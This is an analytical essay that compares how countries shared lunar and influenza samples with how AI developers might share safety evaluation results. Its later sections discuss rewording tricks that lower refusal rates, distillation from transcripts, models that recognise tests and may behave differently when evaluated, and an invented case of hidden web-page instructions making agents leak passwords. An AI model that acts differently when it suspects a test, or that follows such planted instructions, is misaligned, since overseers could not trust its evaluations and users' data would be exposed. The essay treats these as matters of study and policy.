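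China gained prestige from giving the UN a lunar sample, but very little else. More than 400 guests attended the handover on 14 September 2026, where CNSA head Shan Zhongde presented the gift as putting Xi's global initiatives into practice. The director of the UN's space office called the gift and China's sharing of research data "a perfect illustration" that space belongs to everyone. The sample is only for display, so there is no reason to expect new measurements from it.

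Premise 2 therefore holds for most of what China shared. The 2022 transfer to Russia became an exchange, and the 2026 transfer may become one, but France and the UN owed no samples in return. CNSA's standard loan agreement requires borrowers to return the borrowed sample but does not require them to supply one of their own. The 2021 study is less clear. CNSA did not ask the foreign scientists for samples, but those scientists planned much of the project and wrote the first draft. The Beijing laboratory would have had less reason to include them without their expertise.

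The published measurements are the clearest example of unilateral sharing and the counterpart of AI evaluation results. None of the deals described above made one country's release of measurements conditional on another's. Negotiating for two specks of Luna 20 rock took over a year, but anyone with access to a library could read what Caltech found in them. Scientists publish partly because it earns them credit, whatever their competitors do. Companies have no equally reliable reward for publishing test results that make their products look dangerous.

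Only an owner of lunar samples can return a gift of samples in kind, and few countries can offer an instrument worth flying to the Moon, but any competent laboratory can check a result. The Soviet confirmation of the Apollo soil results was valuable because it came from a rival. An AI developer might similarly gain from letting a competitor repeat its safety tests, even if the competitor had no results of its own to offer.

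### China's loans to American universities

In April 2025, CNSA selected Brown University and Stony Brook University to borrow its Moon samples, although restrictions imposed by Congress had kept Chinese researchers from getting NASA's (Science, 2025). The two countries were also in a trade war, with American tariffs of up to 245% on Chinese goods and Chinese tariffs of 125% on American ones, according to the BBC's *China shares rare Moon rocks with US despite trade war*. China may have been generous, hoping for American samples, or trying to make the United States look bad. It may have had more than one of these motives, and different officials may have had different ones.

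The selection procedure is the best evidence that China was being generous. American applicants entered the same competition as everyone else and did well. Dang (2024), in *Decoding China*, reports that five of the ten candidates in an April 2024 round were from the United States, including Ryan Zeigler, NASA's curator of Moon rocks. Shan's description of the samples as "a shared treasure for all humanity" is weaker evidence, because heads of space agencies tend to say such things at ceremonies. John Logsdon, a former director of the Space Policy Institute at George Washington University, had less reason to flatter China, and he told the BBC that the loans had "very little to do with politics". He saw no military significance in studying lunar samples and considered such cooperation normal in science.

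This generosity also required little material. If all seven borrowers received as much as the Open University's 60 milligrams, the whole round would use about 0.02% of the Chang'e-5 samples.

China also appears to have wanted something in return. On 17 December 2020, just after the Chang'e-5 capsule landed, a Chinese official called the Wolf Amendment "unfortunate", according to Spaceflight Now's *Chinese mission returned nearly 4 pounds of lunar samples*. In June 2024, Chinese officials invited scientists from all countries to apply for samples, but also called on the United States to "remove the obstacle" to regular cooperation, according to ABC News' *China calls on scientists of all nations to study lunar samples*. That year the two countries' space officials tried to negotiate an exchange of Moon samples, according to the BBC, but apparently without success. Separately, NASA had obtained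 an exemption that would have let it fund American work on the Chinese samples, but its talks with CNSA on a loan agreement failed over what Stony Brook University calls "unresolved issues". Chinese access to Apollo rock may have been one of them, though neither side appears to have said so.

The loans fit this explanation poorly. CNSA announced them after the reported attempt at an exchange, and lent the samples to two universities that could not complete a swap, because they do not own the Apollo collection and cannot change American law. China might still get a scientific return. *China is sharing priceless moon samples with international partners* notes that Stony Brook can compare Apollo and Chang'e-5 material in the same laboratory. Chinese scientists can't borrow Apollo samples, but they could use the published comparison.

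China's loans may also have embarrassed the United States, since both Science and the BBC contrasted them with the American restrictions. Baptista, reporting for Reuters, described the loans as Beijing's latest move to increase the international influence of its lunar programme. Among the recipients, Frédéric Moynier of the Paris team told Science that China was "setting a very positive example for scientific cooperation", but Mahesh Anand of the Open University praised both countries and wished that others would follow "the footsteps of the U.S. and now China".

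The United States has used its own Moon rocks in this way. In *Moon Rocks At Home*, Baker describes carrying three of them around Germany in 1976 to show the public that America was ahead of the Soviet Union in science and technology. Nobody involved in the Chinese loans has stated such a purpose. But China can benefit from the contrast without intending it, because Congress created it in 2011 and journalists mention it whenever they report on the samples.

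If American law changed to let NASA lend samples to Chinese laboratories, China's response would help show why it has been lending to Americans. China would have good reason to continue if it wanted Apollo samples in return, but if it mainly wanted to look more open than the United States, that contrast would be gone. So far, China has benefited from the loans while giving up little, because it got the credit as soon as it announced them.

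## Stability: why sample sharing lasted and where it broke down

Premise 3 is that the sharing was stable. A long record of sharing shows this only if one side had a reason to stop at some point. NASA has lent Apollo samples since 1969, but mostly to scientists in countries on good terms with the United States, so nobody had much reason to stop.

By this standard, we can learn little from several of the lunar cases. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to exchange samples in 1971, when their relations were improving, and the last Soviet samples reached Earth in 1976, before relations collapsed at the end of the decade. China gave samples to France and Russia, and it wanted closer ties with both governments.

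China's sharing with American scientists is a much better test of stability. Since 2021 it has faced an American law against cooperation, a failed negotiation between the two space agencies, a trade war and a congressional investigation. Sharing can end if the giver stops offering or the recipient stops accepting. China has kept offering, and most of the obstacles have been on the American side.

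### The Wolf Amendment

Frank Wolf, then a Republican congressman from Virginia, wrote the amendment in 2011, citing China's human rights abuses and its efforts to acquire foreign technology for its military. It is a clause in the annual act that funds NASA, so it lapses unless Congress renews it, which Congress has done every year. The current version bars NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy from spending money to work "bilaterally in any way with China or any Chinese-owned company". It also bars NASA from hosting official Chinese visitors at its facilities.

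An activity can go ahead despite the ban if Congress passes a law specifically authorizing it, or if NASA certifies it after consulting the FBI. NASA must certify that the activity poses "no risk" of giving China technology, data or other information that matters for national or economic security. It must also certify that nobody involved will knowingly deal with officials whom the United States has found to be directly involved in human rights violations. NASA must submit the certification to the FBI and the appropriations committees of both houses of Congress at least 30 days before the activity, and include the activity's purpose, agenda, main participants, place and time. Press reports often wrongly describe the FBI as the body that certifies.

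"No risk" is a demanding standard for scientific cooperation, but a loan of Chinese rock meets it more easily than most because the valuable material goes from China to the United States.

The rule restricts only work done "bilaterally". Northwestern University's *NASA Compliance Updates*, a guide for its researchers, explains how this works in practice. If everyone who wrote a paper works in the United States or China, the paper is bilateral and NASA money can't support it. If some of them work in a third country, it generally counts as multilateral and is allowed. Their citizenship doesn't matter. NASA-funded scientists may use publicly available Chinese data, but they may not sign an agreement with a Chinese organization to obtain data.

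These rules restrict some forms of lunar sharing much more than others. NASA's guidance usually permits papers like the 2021 dating study, which had authors in five countries, and any NASA-funded scientist can use the study's published data without permission. But an American university that borrows a sample from CNSA signs a contract with a Chinese government agency, which is clearly bilateral cooperation. The ban therefore most restricts borrowing samples, the form of sharing that would benefit American scientists most.

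### NASA's exception and the failed talks

At a meeting in 2021, scientists asked NASA's Jim Green about swapping Apollo samples for Chang'e-5 samples, according to SpaceNews. NASA officials ruled out a bilateral exchange that year, but American researchers kept lobbying for access. On 29 November 2023, NASA told them in an internal email obtained by SpaceNews that it had "certified its intent to Congress" to let NASA-funded scientists apply to CNSA for samples. NASA gave a scientific reason, that the rocks came from a part of the Moon it had never sampled, and also appealed to fairness, since Americans would get "the same research opportunities as scientists around the world". The exception covered only Chang'e-5 material, and applicants had about three weeks to apply.

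Officials on both sides were ungracious about it. On 12 December Nicholas Burns, the American ambassador in Beijing, said he did not believe that China had "shown much of an interest in working with the US" in space. CNSA's spokesman, Xu Hongliang, replied in an interview (Zhao, 2023, *Nation open to sharing lunar samples in fair, equal manner*). He welcomed American applicants but found it confusing that the United States wanted Chinese samples while keeping the Wolf Amendment. He also complained that, after talks on civil space in 2015, 2016 and 2017, the United States had never hosted the round due in 2018. The Americans still applied, and CNSA interviewed them.

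However, the exception only allowed scientists to apply. To receive any rock, they needed a loan agreement, which NASA tried to negotiate with CNSA. In 2024 NASA's administrator, Bill Nelson, told CNN that lawyers were checking whether the "instructions and guardrails that the Chinese are insisting on" would break American law, and that he had not seen a violation so far, according to KTVZ's *NASA administrator weighs in on China's historic lunar far side samples*. West Hawaii Today's *Moon sample talks show space engagement by rivals US and China* reported that by October 2024 Nelson had assured members of Congress that the talks raised no security concerns, but NASA was still waiting for China to clarify the loan terms. Baptista reported that Nelson also expected to need another national security certification before any rock could go to an American university.

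The talks had failed by April 2025, and neither agency appears to have explained why. An American government agency might have found it hard to accept CNSA's right to take legal action against borrowers, but this is a guess.

When the talks failed, the ban on NASA funding applied again. Timothy Glotch's project at Stony Brook had to rely on university money, and Stephen Parman, who leads the Brown team, told David that it would not use NASA funds either. A scientist whose university would not pay could not take part. Avoiding NASA money keeps the projects legal but makes them awkward to run. Glotch is a co-investigator on a NASA spacecraft now orbiting the Moon and leads a research group within a NASA institute, according to Stony Brook University. His laboratory therefore has to keep the Chang'e-5 work apart from much of what it normally does.

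The failure of the Chang'e-5 process may also affect access to later samples. In May 2024 Lori Glaze, who directed NASA's planetary science division, said that whether NASA sought Chang'e-6 samples would depend on how the Chang'e-5 process turned out, David reported.

### The loans announced during the trade war

CNSA chose two American universities in April 2025, during the trade war. This is the best evidence that China's willingness to share is stable. China had restricted exports of several rare earth metals earlier that month, and CNSA could easily have used the failed talks with NASA as a respectable excuse to drop the Americans.

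Two facts weaken this evidence. First, scientific relations were in better shape than trade relations. Semafor's *China shares rare lunar rocks with US scientists* (2025) pointed out that the two governments had renewed a key cooperation agreement late in 2024. Second, CNSA did no more than announce the loans that month. China's offer survived the trade war, but the Americans probably still had no samples at the end of 2025, so there is still no known case of CNSA delivering a sample to an American borrower while relations were bad.

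### The 2026 renewal and the committee report

Congress renewed the Wolf Amendment on 23 January 2026. The next month John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, and Senator Chuck Grassley asked NASA how it had been enforcing the ban. *Research Security for America's Future in Space* (2026), which the committee published in May, argues that NASA had barely enforced it and that universities had falsely assured NASA that they were complying.

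Committee staff searched Dimensions, a commercial database of scientific papers, for papers that acknowledged NASA and whose authors all worked in the United States or China. They checked each paper's authors by hand and read the acknowledgements, keeping papers that cited a NASA grant number or acknowledged NASA funding. They discarded papers that had only used NASA data and papers with very long author lists.

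The staff found more than 2,000 papers from the previous ten years, not all of them directly funded by NASA, and flagged "hundreds" as actual or potential violations. The committee does not give an exact number. It contrasts these papers with the fewer than 50 certifications NASA has made under the amendment, including those for conferences and meetings.

The gap is large enough to suggest that much of this work went ahead without certification. But a paper's author list doesn't reliably show who collaborated during the NASA-funded work. Ropes & Gray, a law firm that advises universities, gives the example of a researcher who does the work in the United States, then takes a job at a Chinese university before the paper appears. The paper may list both employers even though no Chinese institution took part. The firm also objects that the amendment doesn't mention universities, and that NASA's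 guidebook for grant applicants only began to count Chinese universities as covered in February 2021. The committee's search went back to 2015, but the committee points out that NASA has had public guidance on the ban since at least 2013.

The firm also objects that the committee did not consider researchers who are partly funded by NASA and have a separate project with a Chinese institution, funded by someone else. Glotch's arrangement for the Moon samples at Stony Brook closely fits this description. NASA allowed the project to go ahead with other funding, but a cautious university lawyer might still want a clearer rule.

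NASA largely accepted the criticism, according to the committee. The agency set up a research security office, began using software to look for problems and started revising its grant terms. It also reviewed an award to Arizona State University that a Stanford professor had been working on, and concluded that several of the university's assurances that it had no Chinese collaborators appeared to be false. In a House Select Committee on China press release, Moolenaar said that NASA had "worked cooperatively" and had acknowledged that it needed to improve.

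The committee recommends much tougher enforcement, including a joint task force with the Justice Department and suspending universities that repeatedly break the rule from federal awards for at least a year. It also wants to ban federally funded researchers from working with any institution on a US government restricted list, even as part of a multinational team. American scientists have had most of their access to Chang'e-5 material through such teams, and the ban would narrow that route if a Chinese partner were on a restricted list.

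None of the committee's 21 numbered case studies involves Moon samples. Many cover subjects with obvious military uses, such as radar, robot swarms and aircraft control, though others cover tides and air pollution. So the committee was not trying to stop lunar research. But a university asked to sign a contract with CNSA in late 2026 has more to worry about than one asked in early 2025, because a false assurance to NASA could cost it three times the government's losses.

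The committee also rejects the common argument that banning scientific cooperation achieves nothing because scientists publish their results anyway. It argues that a paper leaves out failed experiments, fixes for faulty equipment and the reasons for choosing one method over another, all of which collaborators learn as they work. This is a fair point, and it applies to the 2021 dating study, whose foreign authors did much of the planning. But it is an argument against working together, and it hardly applies to sharing finished measurements.

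Premise 3 therefore holds for only some forms of lunar sharing. Chinese laboratories kept publishing measurements, and American scientists kept joining their teams, through the trade war and the renewal of the ban. China's offer of loans also stood, but the loans to American universities stalled. A Beijing laboratory could date Apollo soil in 2007, but the Wolf Amendment has since effectively barred Chinese scientists from American Moon samples, as The Express Tribune notes.

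### Conditions that may have kept the sharing going

Premise 4 requires AI evaluation results to resemble lunar samples in whatever respects made sharing stable. Seven conditions were present in most cases where sharing continued.

1. The samples had little military or commercial value. NASA was able to tell Congress that applying for them posed no security risk, which it could hardly have said about rocket engines. Lunar soil might one day supply astronauts with water or building material, but no country is close to depending on it.
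2. China kept the technology that had fetched the samples. Chang'e-5 landed on the Moon, took off again, docked in lunar orbit and returned through the Earth's atmosphere at high speed. Some of this is useful for missiles and military satellites, but a geologist with a chip of basalt learns nothing about it.
3. CNSA kept nearly all the Chang'e-5 material and could recall its research loans at short notice.
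4. Chinese scientists went first. By the time foreigners could apply on their own, Chinese researchers had already discovered a new mineral in the samples, which made China the third country to find one on the Moon, according to Zhao. Foreign scientists did work on the first batch in 2021, but with a Chinese laboratory that shared the credit.
5. Other laboratories could check the results, as the Soviet tests of Apollo soil showed. Stony Brook expects its own work to help CNSA calibrate measurements of how long lunar soil has been exposed at the surface.
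6. Giving brought prestige, as with China's gift to the United Nations and its loans to American universities.
7. Recipients could accept the samples legally and had money to study them. This was true of the borrowers in Paris, Cologne and Milton Keynes, but not of an American scientist who relied on NASA.

The evidence for the seventh condition is much better than for the others. All seven borrowers won samples from the same mission in the same competition, presumably on similar terms. By late 2025, researchers in other countries were studying their samples, while the two American universities were still having trouble getting access to theirs. The most obvious difference between the two groups is that American law applies to only one of them.

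The first six conditions applied both to the loans that went ahead and to those that stalled, so we can't tell from the lunar cases which of them mattered. China might have shared just as much if its own scientists had not studied the samples first, but it has never tried sharing them that way. The low value of the samples is the most likely of the six to have mattered, because a government has reason to withhold something that would help a rival's army or industry. To test that, we need a case in which the recipients could gain a military or industrial advantage from what they were given.

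### Indonesia and the bird flu samples

Countries have shared influenza viruses since the 1950s through a network of laboratories run by the World Health Organization (WHO). Flu viruses change constantly, so vaccine makers need recent samples. National laboratories sent samples to the network free of charge, and the network identified the strains and passed suitable ones to manufacturers.

In the mid-2000s the most worrying strain was H5N1, a bird flu that killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. By early 2007 Indonesia had recorded more deaths from it than any other country. Indonesia had been sending its samples to the network, but learned that an Australian company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine without Indonesia's agreement. In a pandemic, Indonesia would probably have struggled to buy the vaccine, because richer countries had already reserved much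 of the world's production.

Indonesia stopped sending samples. Its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, argued that poor countries were giving away viruses and then having to pay for the products made from them. Critics replied that withholding samples put everyone at risk, including Indonesians, because scientists could not tell whether the virus was getting better at spreading between people. The dispute took so long to settle partly because both arguments were reasonable. WHO's member states agreed on new terms in 2011. Manufacturers that receive potential pandemic viruses from the network must now promise something in return, such as a share of their vaccines, and companies that use the network help pay for it.

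| Condition | Chinese Moon samples | Indonesian H5N1 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Little military or commercial value | Yes | No, companies could make vaccines from them |
| The giver keeps the key technology | Yes | No, foreign companies had the vaccine technology |
| The giver keeps most of the material and can recall the rest | Yes | No, any suitable laboratory can grow more virus |
| The giver's scientists go first | Mostly | Often not, according to Indonesian complaints |
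| Others can check the results | Yes | Yes |
| Giving brings prestige | Yes | Very little |
| Recipients can legally accept and have funding | Not with NASA money | Yes |

Unlike the American borrowers, the influenza network could legally exchange samples, had laboratories with money, and had been sharing for about half a century. Indonesia also had no serious quarrel with Australia. It stopped sending samples because it found out what a recipient had done with them, so good relations and a long history were not enough to keep the sharing going.

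Five of the seven conditions were missing or weak in Indonesia's case, so the comparison can't prove that commercial value was decisive. Commercial value is still the most likely explanation, because Indonesia complained mainly about vaccines and the 2011 agreement dealt mainly with vaccines and money. The agreement also shows that sharing valuable material can resume if the giver gets a share of the benefit, although reaching it took four years of negotiation.

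These seven conditions are based on few cases. Only four countries have brought back samples from the Moon or an asteroid and then shared them. Only one pair, the United States and China, has tried to share samples through a long period of worsening relations, and only one loan round had both successes and failures to compare. Including the influenza dispute, there have been two clear breakdowns, each with a different apparent cause. Some of the seven conditions may not matter, and there may be others that have not yet appeared in any case.

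## Evaluation results: what they contain and what they give away

If lunar sharing lasted because the samples had little military or commercial value, premise 4 holds only if AI evaluation results also have little. Whether they do depends on how much a developer shares, which can range from the word "pass" to a copy of the model.

### The layers of an evaluation result

In this invented example, a company is about to release a model and wants to know how often it refuses dangerous biology questions. The company writes 500 questions and decides that the model passes if it refuses at least 95% of them, then asks the model each question once. It also asks a version of the model without safeguards the same questions, to see how many that version can answer correctly.

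| Layer | What the invented company could disclose |
|---|---|
| Verdict | The model passed |
| Score with uncertainty | The model refused 485 questions, or 97% (95% confidence interval: 95.1% to 98.2%). Without safeguards, it answered 350 correctly, or 70% |
| Summary of method | Biologists wrote the questions in plain English, and two experts graded each answer |
| Transcripts | The full text of all 1,000 exchanges |
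| Test questions | All 500 questions |
| Elicitation details | A way of rewording the questions that cut refusals to 310, or 62% |
| Access to the model | Permission to question the model, or a copy of it |

A verdict of "pass" gives a competitor almost no information. It shows that the model met the company's own standard, but not how much biological knowledge the model contains. Nobody can use the verdict to build or misuse anything, but a competitor also has no particular reason to believe it.

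A verdict about ability can reveal more. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that the two American developers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had consulted the US government on what to disclose and when. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that they will not publish their methods. But they disclosed in their statement that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and not in the newer American "post-quantum" standards. A rival developer now knows that AI can find such weaknesses and roughly where to look. Even vague news of the findings had effects. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending* that a week of conflicting warnings rattled markets.

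In the biology example, the score shows how narrow the pass was. The confidence interval is the range of refusal rates reasonably consistent with the result. Its lower end is barely above the 95% threshold, so a slightly different set of questions might have produced a fail. The 70% score without safeguards is more sensitive, because it shows safety researchers how much depends on the refusals but also shows a would-be attacker that the model is worth attacking. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, warns that leaked results could steer competitors towards research they had not thought promising.

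A summary of the method lets readers judge how far to trust the score. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a reporting standard with 28 criteria after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The standard covers tests of chemical and biological ability rather than refusal tests, but most of the criteria would suit both. These include the number of questions, who wrote the answer key, how closely the graders agreed, and which safeguards were on.

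These details matter because the test method can change the conclusion. In a hypothetical example from the standard, a model scores 47.3% under ordinary conditions and 63.7% when testers add software to help it work through the task, allow it more time and text, and count the best of five attempts. Another example in the standard treats a score below 60% as strong evidence that a model lacks the dangerous ability. Testers who applied that threshold could therefore clear the model if they tested it only under ordinary conditions.

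A competitor could use the summary to improve its own tests, but would learn little about building a better model. McCaslin and colleagues also let developers leave out hazardous details if they show those details to an independent body, such as a government institute, which then vouches for them in the published report.

With the transcripts, a competitor can see which 15 questions got past the refusals and check its own model for the same gap. It could also train its model on the 485 refusals, which would be harmless and might help. But the exchanges with the unprotected model are more or less a handbook, because they include 350 correct answers to dangerous biology questions.

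Other companies could use the test questions to run the same test and compare their models' scores. The questions do more than any other layer to make results comparable, but they also show which problems experts think a weapon-maker would need to solve.

Elicitation means the prompting, tools and training that testers use to bring out everything a model can do. The rewording trick is probably the most useful item in the table for a competitor's safety team, which can try it on its own model the same day. Anyone could also use it to attack the released model until the company fixes the problem. Other elicitation methods improve a model's ordinary work. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, gives the example of telling a model to "think step by step". This instruction greatly improved performance on many tasks, and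 some developers now include it in their models' standing instructions.

A competitor with access to the model can repeat every test and invent new ones. If the competitor can only send questions, the developer can monitor them and cut off access. But a competitor with a copy of the trained parameters can try to remove the safeguards, and the developer can't stop it. Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have already accepted that risk.

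### Transcripts and distillation

Commercial rivals also have reason to want transcripts for distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Transcripts are useful for this because they often contain worked solutions as well as answers. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, so a worked solution trains it on every step instead of leaving it to find the steps from the answer alone.

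Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, measured the difference with a small open-weight model that could solve under 1% of a set of school maths problems. Training it on questions and answers alone raised its score to 3%. Training it on worked solutions from commercial OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models raised its score to between 52% and 55%. The gap was much smaller on harder maths, where answers alone gave 11% and worked solutions gave between 12% and 16%. The school maths result probably exaggerates how much ability a copier can take, because some of the gain may have come from learning to write out a solution at all.

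Some developers already hide a model's full reasoning from customers or show them only a summary. Allouah and colleagues found that training a copy on summaries still passed on some ability. They also tested defences that alter a model's outputs to make them less useful for training. A copier can get round these defences by giving more weight to the most useful transcripts. Against leading defences, this raised the copy's accuracy by roughly half compared with weighting every transcript equally.

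The invented refusal test would be a poor source for distillation. Its refusals contain almost no biology, and it has only 1,000 exchanges, whereas the main school maths experiments used 5,238 training problems. A rival could learn more from a hacking or programming test, because its transcripts show the model using tools and correcting its mistakes over a long task.

Even then, a competitor may not need the developer's transcripts. Once a model is on sale, the competitor can generate as many transcripts as it can pay for, until the developer notices. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies, themselves rivals, have begun sharing information to detect such attempts at copying. Evaluation transcripts are therefore most valuable to a copier when they show something that customers can't get, such as an unreleased model,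 a version without safeguards, or the model's full reasoning.

### Published questions and models that recognize tests

Published test questions lose their value because the text developers use to train models may include the questions and their answers. Bucknall and colleagues note that this overlap can inflate scores. A company could also train its model to refuse the 500 published biology questions. The model's refusal rate on the test would rise to nearly 100%, but the model would be hardly any safer if it still answered close variants.

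Keeping the questions secret helps, but a model may still recognize a test from its style. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. It asked the models questions such as whether the exchange seemed to have arisen naturally, then calculated how often each model would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give 50%, and the models scored between 76% and 89%. The newest model did best in each of the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google families. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro identified at least 90% of the transcripts from StrongREJECT, a public set of harmful requests, as tests.

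These figures show what models can do when asked directly. It is less clear how often they recognize a test unprompted, or whether they then behave differently. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites experiments in which altering a model's internal representation of being in a test changed how far it complied with harmful requests. But according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Knecht and colleagues found that reasoning models' statements that they are in a test have little effect on their behaviour.

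The two findings may be compatible, because a model can recognize a test without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that models may behave more safely because of what they learned about evaluations in training, even when they never mention a test. If so, publishing detailed descriptions of a test could make later models look safer on it, even if the questions stay secret.

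The 97% refusal rate in the biology example could therefore be too high, if the model was more careful because it suspected a test, or too low, if it answered some questions because it could tell that nobody would act on the answers. A competitor can't tell from the result whether either happened, and the testers may not know either. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches its developer's intentions) because the model seemed to recognize the evaluation.

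Li and colleagues recommend that developers publish, with each test result, a measure of how easily models can recognize the test as a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the testers measured. A more direct check is to adjust the model's internal activity so that it behaves in a test as it does with real users. Hua and colleagues did this in 2025 with a model they had trained to behave differently in tests. But this requires access to the model's internals, which a developer is unlikely to give a competitor.

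### Comparison with a rock measurement

The 2021 dating study of the Chang'e-5 rocks also had several layers of detail. Che and colleagues published an age, its uncertainty, their method and every lead measurement behind the result. The only important thing readers could not get was the disc of rock. An AI developer that shared "in the same way", as the argument's conclusion puts it, would publish everything down to the transcripts and keep back only the model. That is probably much more than most people have in mind when they ask developers to share their results.

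| Property | Age of a Moon rock | Verdict, score and summary of method | Transcripts, questions and elicitation details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others can copy it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The owner can recall it | No | No | No |
| Others can check it | Yes, from the raw data, but new measurements need the rock | Only by running a test of their own | They can regrade the answers, but repeating the test needs the model |
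| It goes out of date | Hardly | Yes, when the model or its safeguards change | Yes, sometimes sooner |
| It does harm if known | No | Rarely | Sometimes |

Evaluation results, like rock measurements, can be copied and can't be recalled once published. CNSA could recall a loaned sample at short notice, but nobody could recall the published age of the rocks. That didn't matter because the age was harmless, and a developer can share a harmless score on the same basis. Sharing an attack method or a set of dangerous answers would require some form of control that the published lunar data never had, so CNSA's loans are a more relevant precedent for those results than its open data.

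Test results are harder to check for AI models than for lunar samples. Anyone can buy access to a released model and ask it 500 biology questions, so a competitor might reasonably accept the 97% after running its own test, although the company may have changed the model since it ran the original. The version without safeguards is not for sale, so the competitor would have to take the 70% on trust.

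Evaluation results also go out of date much faster than measurements of lunar samples. The basalt's estimated age of about two billion years will still be valid next year, but the refusal rate describes one version of a model, tested against the attacks that testers knew about at the time. A new way of rewording questions could make that rate obsolete within a week. Old results are therefore less useful but safer to share. Once a company has blocked an attack, publishing the details does less harm, although the same attack may still work on other companies' models.

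Premise 4 is therefore plausible for verdicts, most scores and summaries of method, if lunar sharing continued because the samples had little military or commercial value. It fails for working attacks and for transcripts that contain dangerous answers. The cryptography findings show that even a verdict can be sensitive if the ability tested is dangerous enough.

### Proposals for sorting what to share

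Two papers from 2025 tried to sort safety information by the risk of sharing it. Thurnherr considered what UK AISI and its American counterpart, now called CAISI, should share with an international network of similar institutes. For each kind of information, Thurnherr asked whether it includes sensitive or proprietary research and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or increase risks to national security. Under this proposal, if either answer is yes, the institutes should not share the information with the network for now, though they might share it with a trusted ally. If both are no, they should share it by default. They should decide unclear cases one by one.

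| Category | What it contains |
|---|---|
| "No Brainers" | Standards for evaluation and risk management, testing software, definitions of an AI incident, lessons about running an institute |
| "Gray Area" | Evaluation results shared after a model's release, detailed evaluation methods, early research, risk estimates and forecasts |
| "High Trust" | Evaluation results shared before release, access to unreleased models, trained parameters and other company secrets, reports of cyber incidents at AI companies |

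Thurnherr's main reason for caution is that the institutes depend on AI companies. If they shared a company's results too freely, the company might stop giving them information it is not legally required to provide. The other worry is that results are more likely to leak when more people receive them. But sharing could also save the institutes from duplicating work, build trust, and discourage developers from moving to whichever country has the weakest standards.

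One objection to the framework is that its safest category, "No Brainers", contains no evaluation results. A network that shared only this category would have common standards and good software, but its members would not learn from one another whether a particular model was dangerous. Under the framework, institutes would also withhold results before a model's release, when a warning would be most useful. Thurnherr could fairly reply that institutes that lost the companies' trust would have no early results to share.

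The categories are also broad. "Evaluation results" could mean a verdict or a thousand transcripts, which carry very different risks. Thurnherr acknowledges that the level of detail matters and that future work should divide the categories more finely. Applying the framework to rivals raises a further problem, because China was not a founding member of the network. Information in the "Gray Area" among friendly governments would presumably be harder to share with Beijing.

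Bucknall and colleagues considered cooperation between rivals, assessing four areas of technical safety work against four risks: that cooperation would advance AI capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other sensitive information, or give someone a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a flaw in shared software. They judged that rivals could more easily cooperate on shared protocols and ways of verifying claims about AI systems than on shared infrastructure and evaluations.

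Besides the risk of exposing national security secrets, they give two main reasons for caution about evaluations. Elicitation techniques can directly improve a rival's models, and a good numerical test of a dangerous ability lets anyone trying to build that ability measure their progress. They suggest that rivals work together on less sensitive subjects, such as a model's tendency to produce false or biased content.

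The paper assesses only the risks of cooperation and leaves the benefits to future work, so evaluations could be the riskiest of the four areas and still the most worthwhile. Most of the subjects it considers safe are not the ones that raise fears of catastrophe, so rivals could follow its advice and learn nothing about each other's most dangerous models.

It also deals mainly with developing test methods together, which exposes more than sending a finished score. One of its historical examples suggests that some information in a sensitive field can be safe to share. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorized detonation of a nuclear weapon. The early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. Similarly, a refusal rate for biology questions might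 be safe to share because it reveals no biological information, even though the subject is dangerous.

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, sorted topics by shared concern instead of by risk. They compared 44 American and Chinese policy and company documents and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. The areas of agreement included the reliability of AI systems. But they collected the documents in April 2024, and the American side of the comparison relied heavily on an executive order by President Biden that has since been rescinded.

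Customers care about reliability, so a company that tells a competitor where its model fails, and how it found out, may help that competitor sell a better one. This may make reliability a harder place for the two countries to start than it seems, even though both care about it and testing it need not involve weapons.

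## Rivalry: when telling a competitor your test results pays

A company that helps a competitor fix its model may lose customers to that competitor, but may also prevent an accident that would hurt them both. Two developers, or two countries, are rivals to the extent that one loses when the other gains. China lost almost nothing when foreign scientists learned the age of its Moon rocks. AI developers can lose a lot by sharing test results, and economists and political scientists have modeled when disclosure is still worth it. Their models leave out most of what goes on inside a real company, but they show what a company would have to believe for sharing to make sense.

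### A single disclosure

In the simplest case, company A has a test result and decides once whether to tell company B. A gains by disclosing if

(fall in the chance of an accident) × (A's loss if the accident happens) > (value of the lead that A gives away)

An accident at B can be expensive for A, because customers may stop trusting AI products in general and governments may restrict both companies.

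Suppose A finds that instructions hidden in web pages can make AI agents leak their users' passwords. A thinks there is a 5% chance that B's agents will cause a major leak this year. If they did, A would lose $2 billion in business. These figures are invented.

| What A tells B | Chance of a leak | A's expected saving | Lead given away | A's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | $0 | $0 | $0 |
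| A warning that the flaw exists | 3% | $40 million | $10 million | $30 million |
| The warning and the method that found the flaw | 2.5% | $50 million | $70 million | −$20 million |

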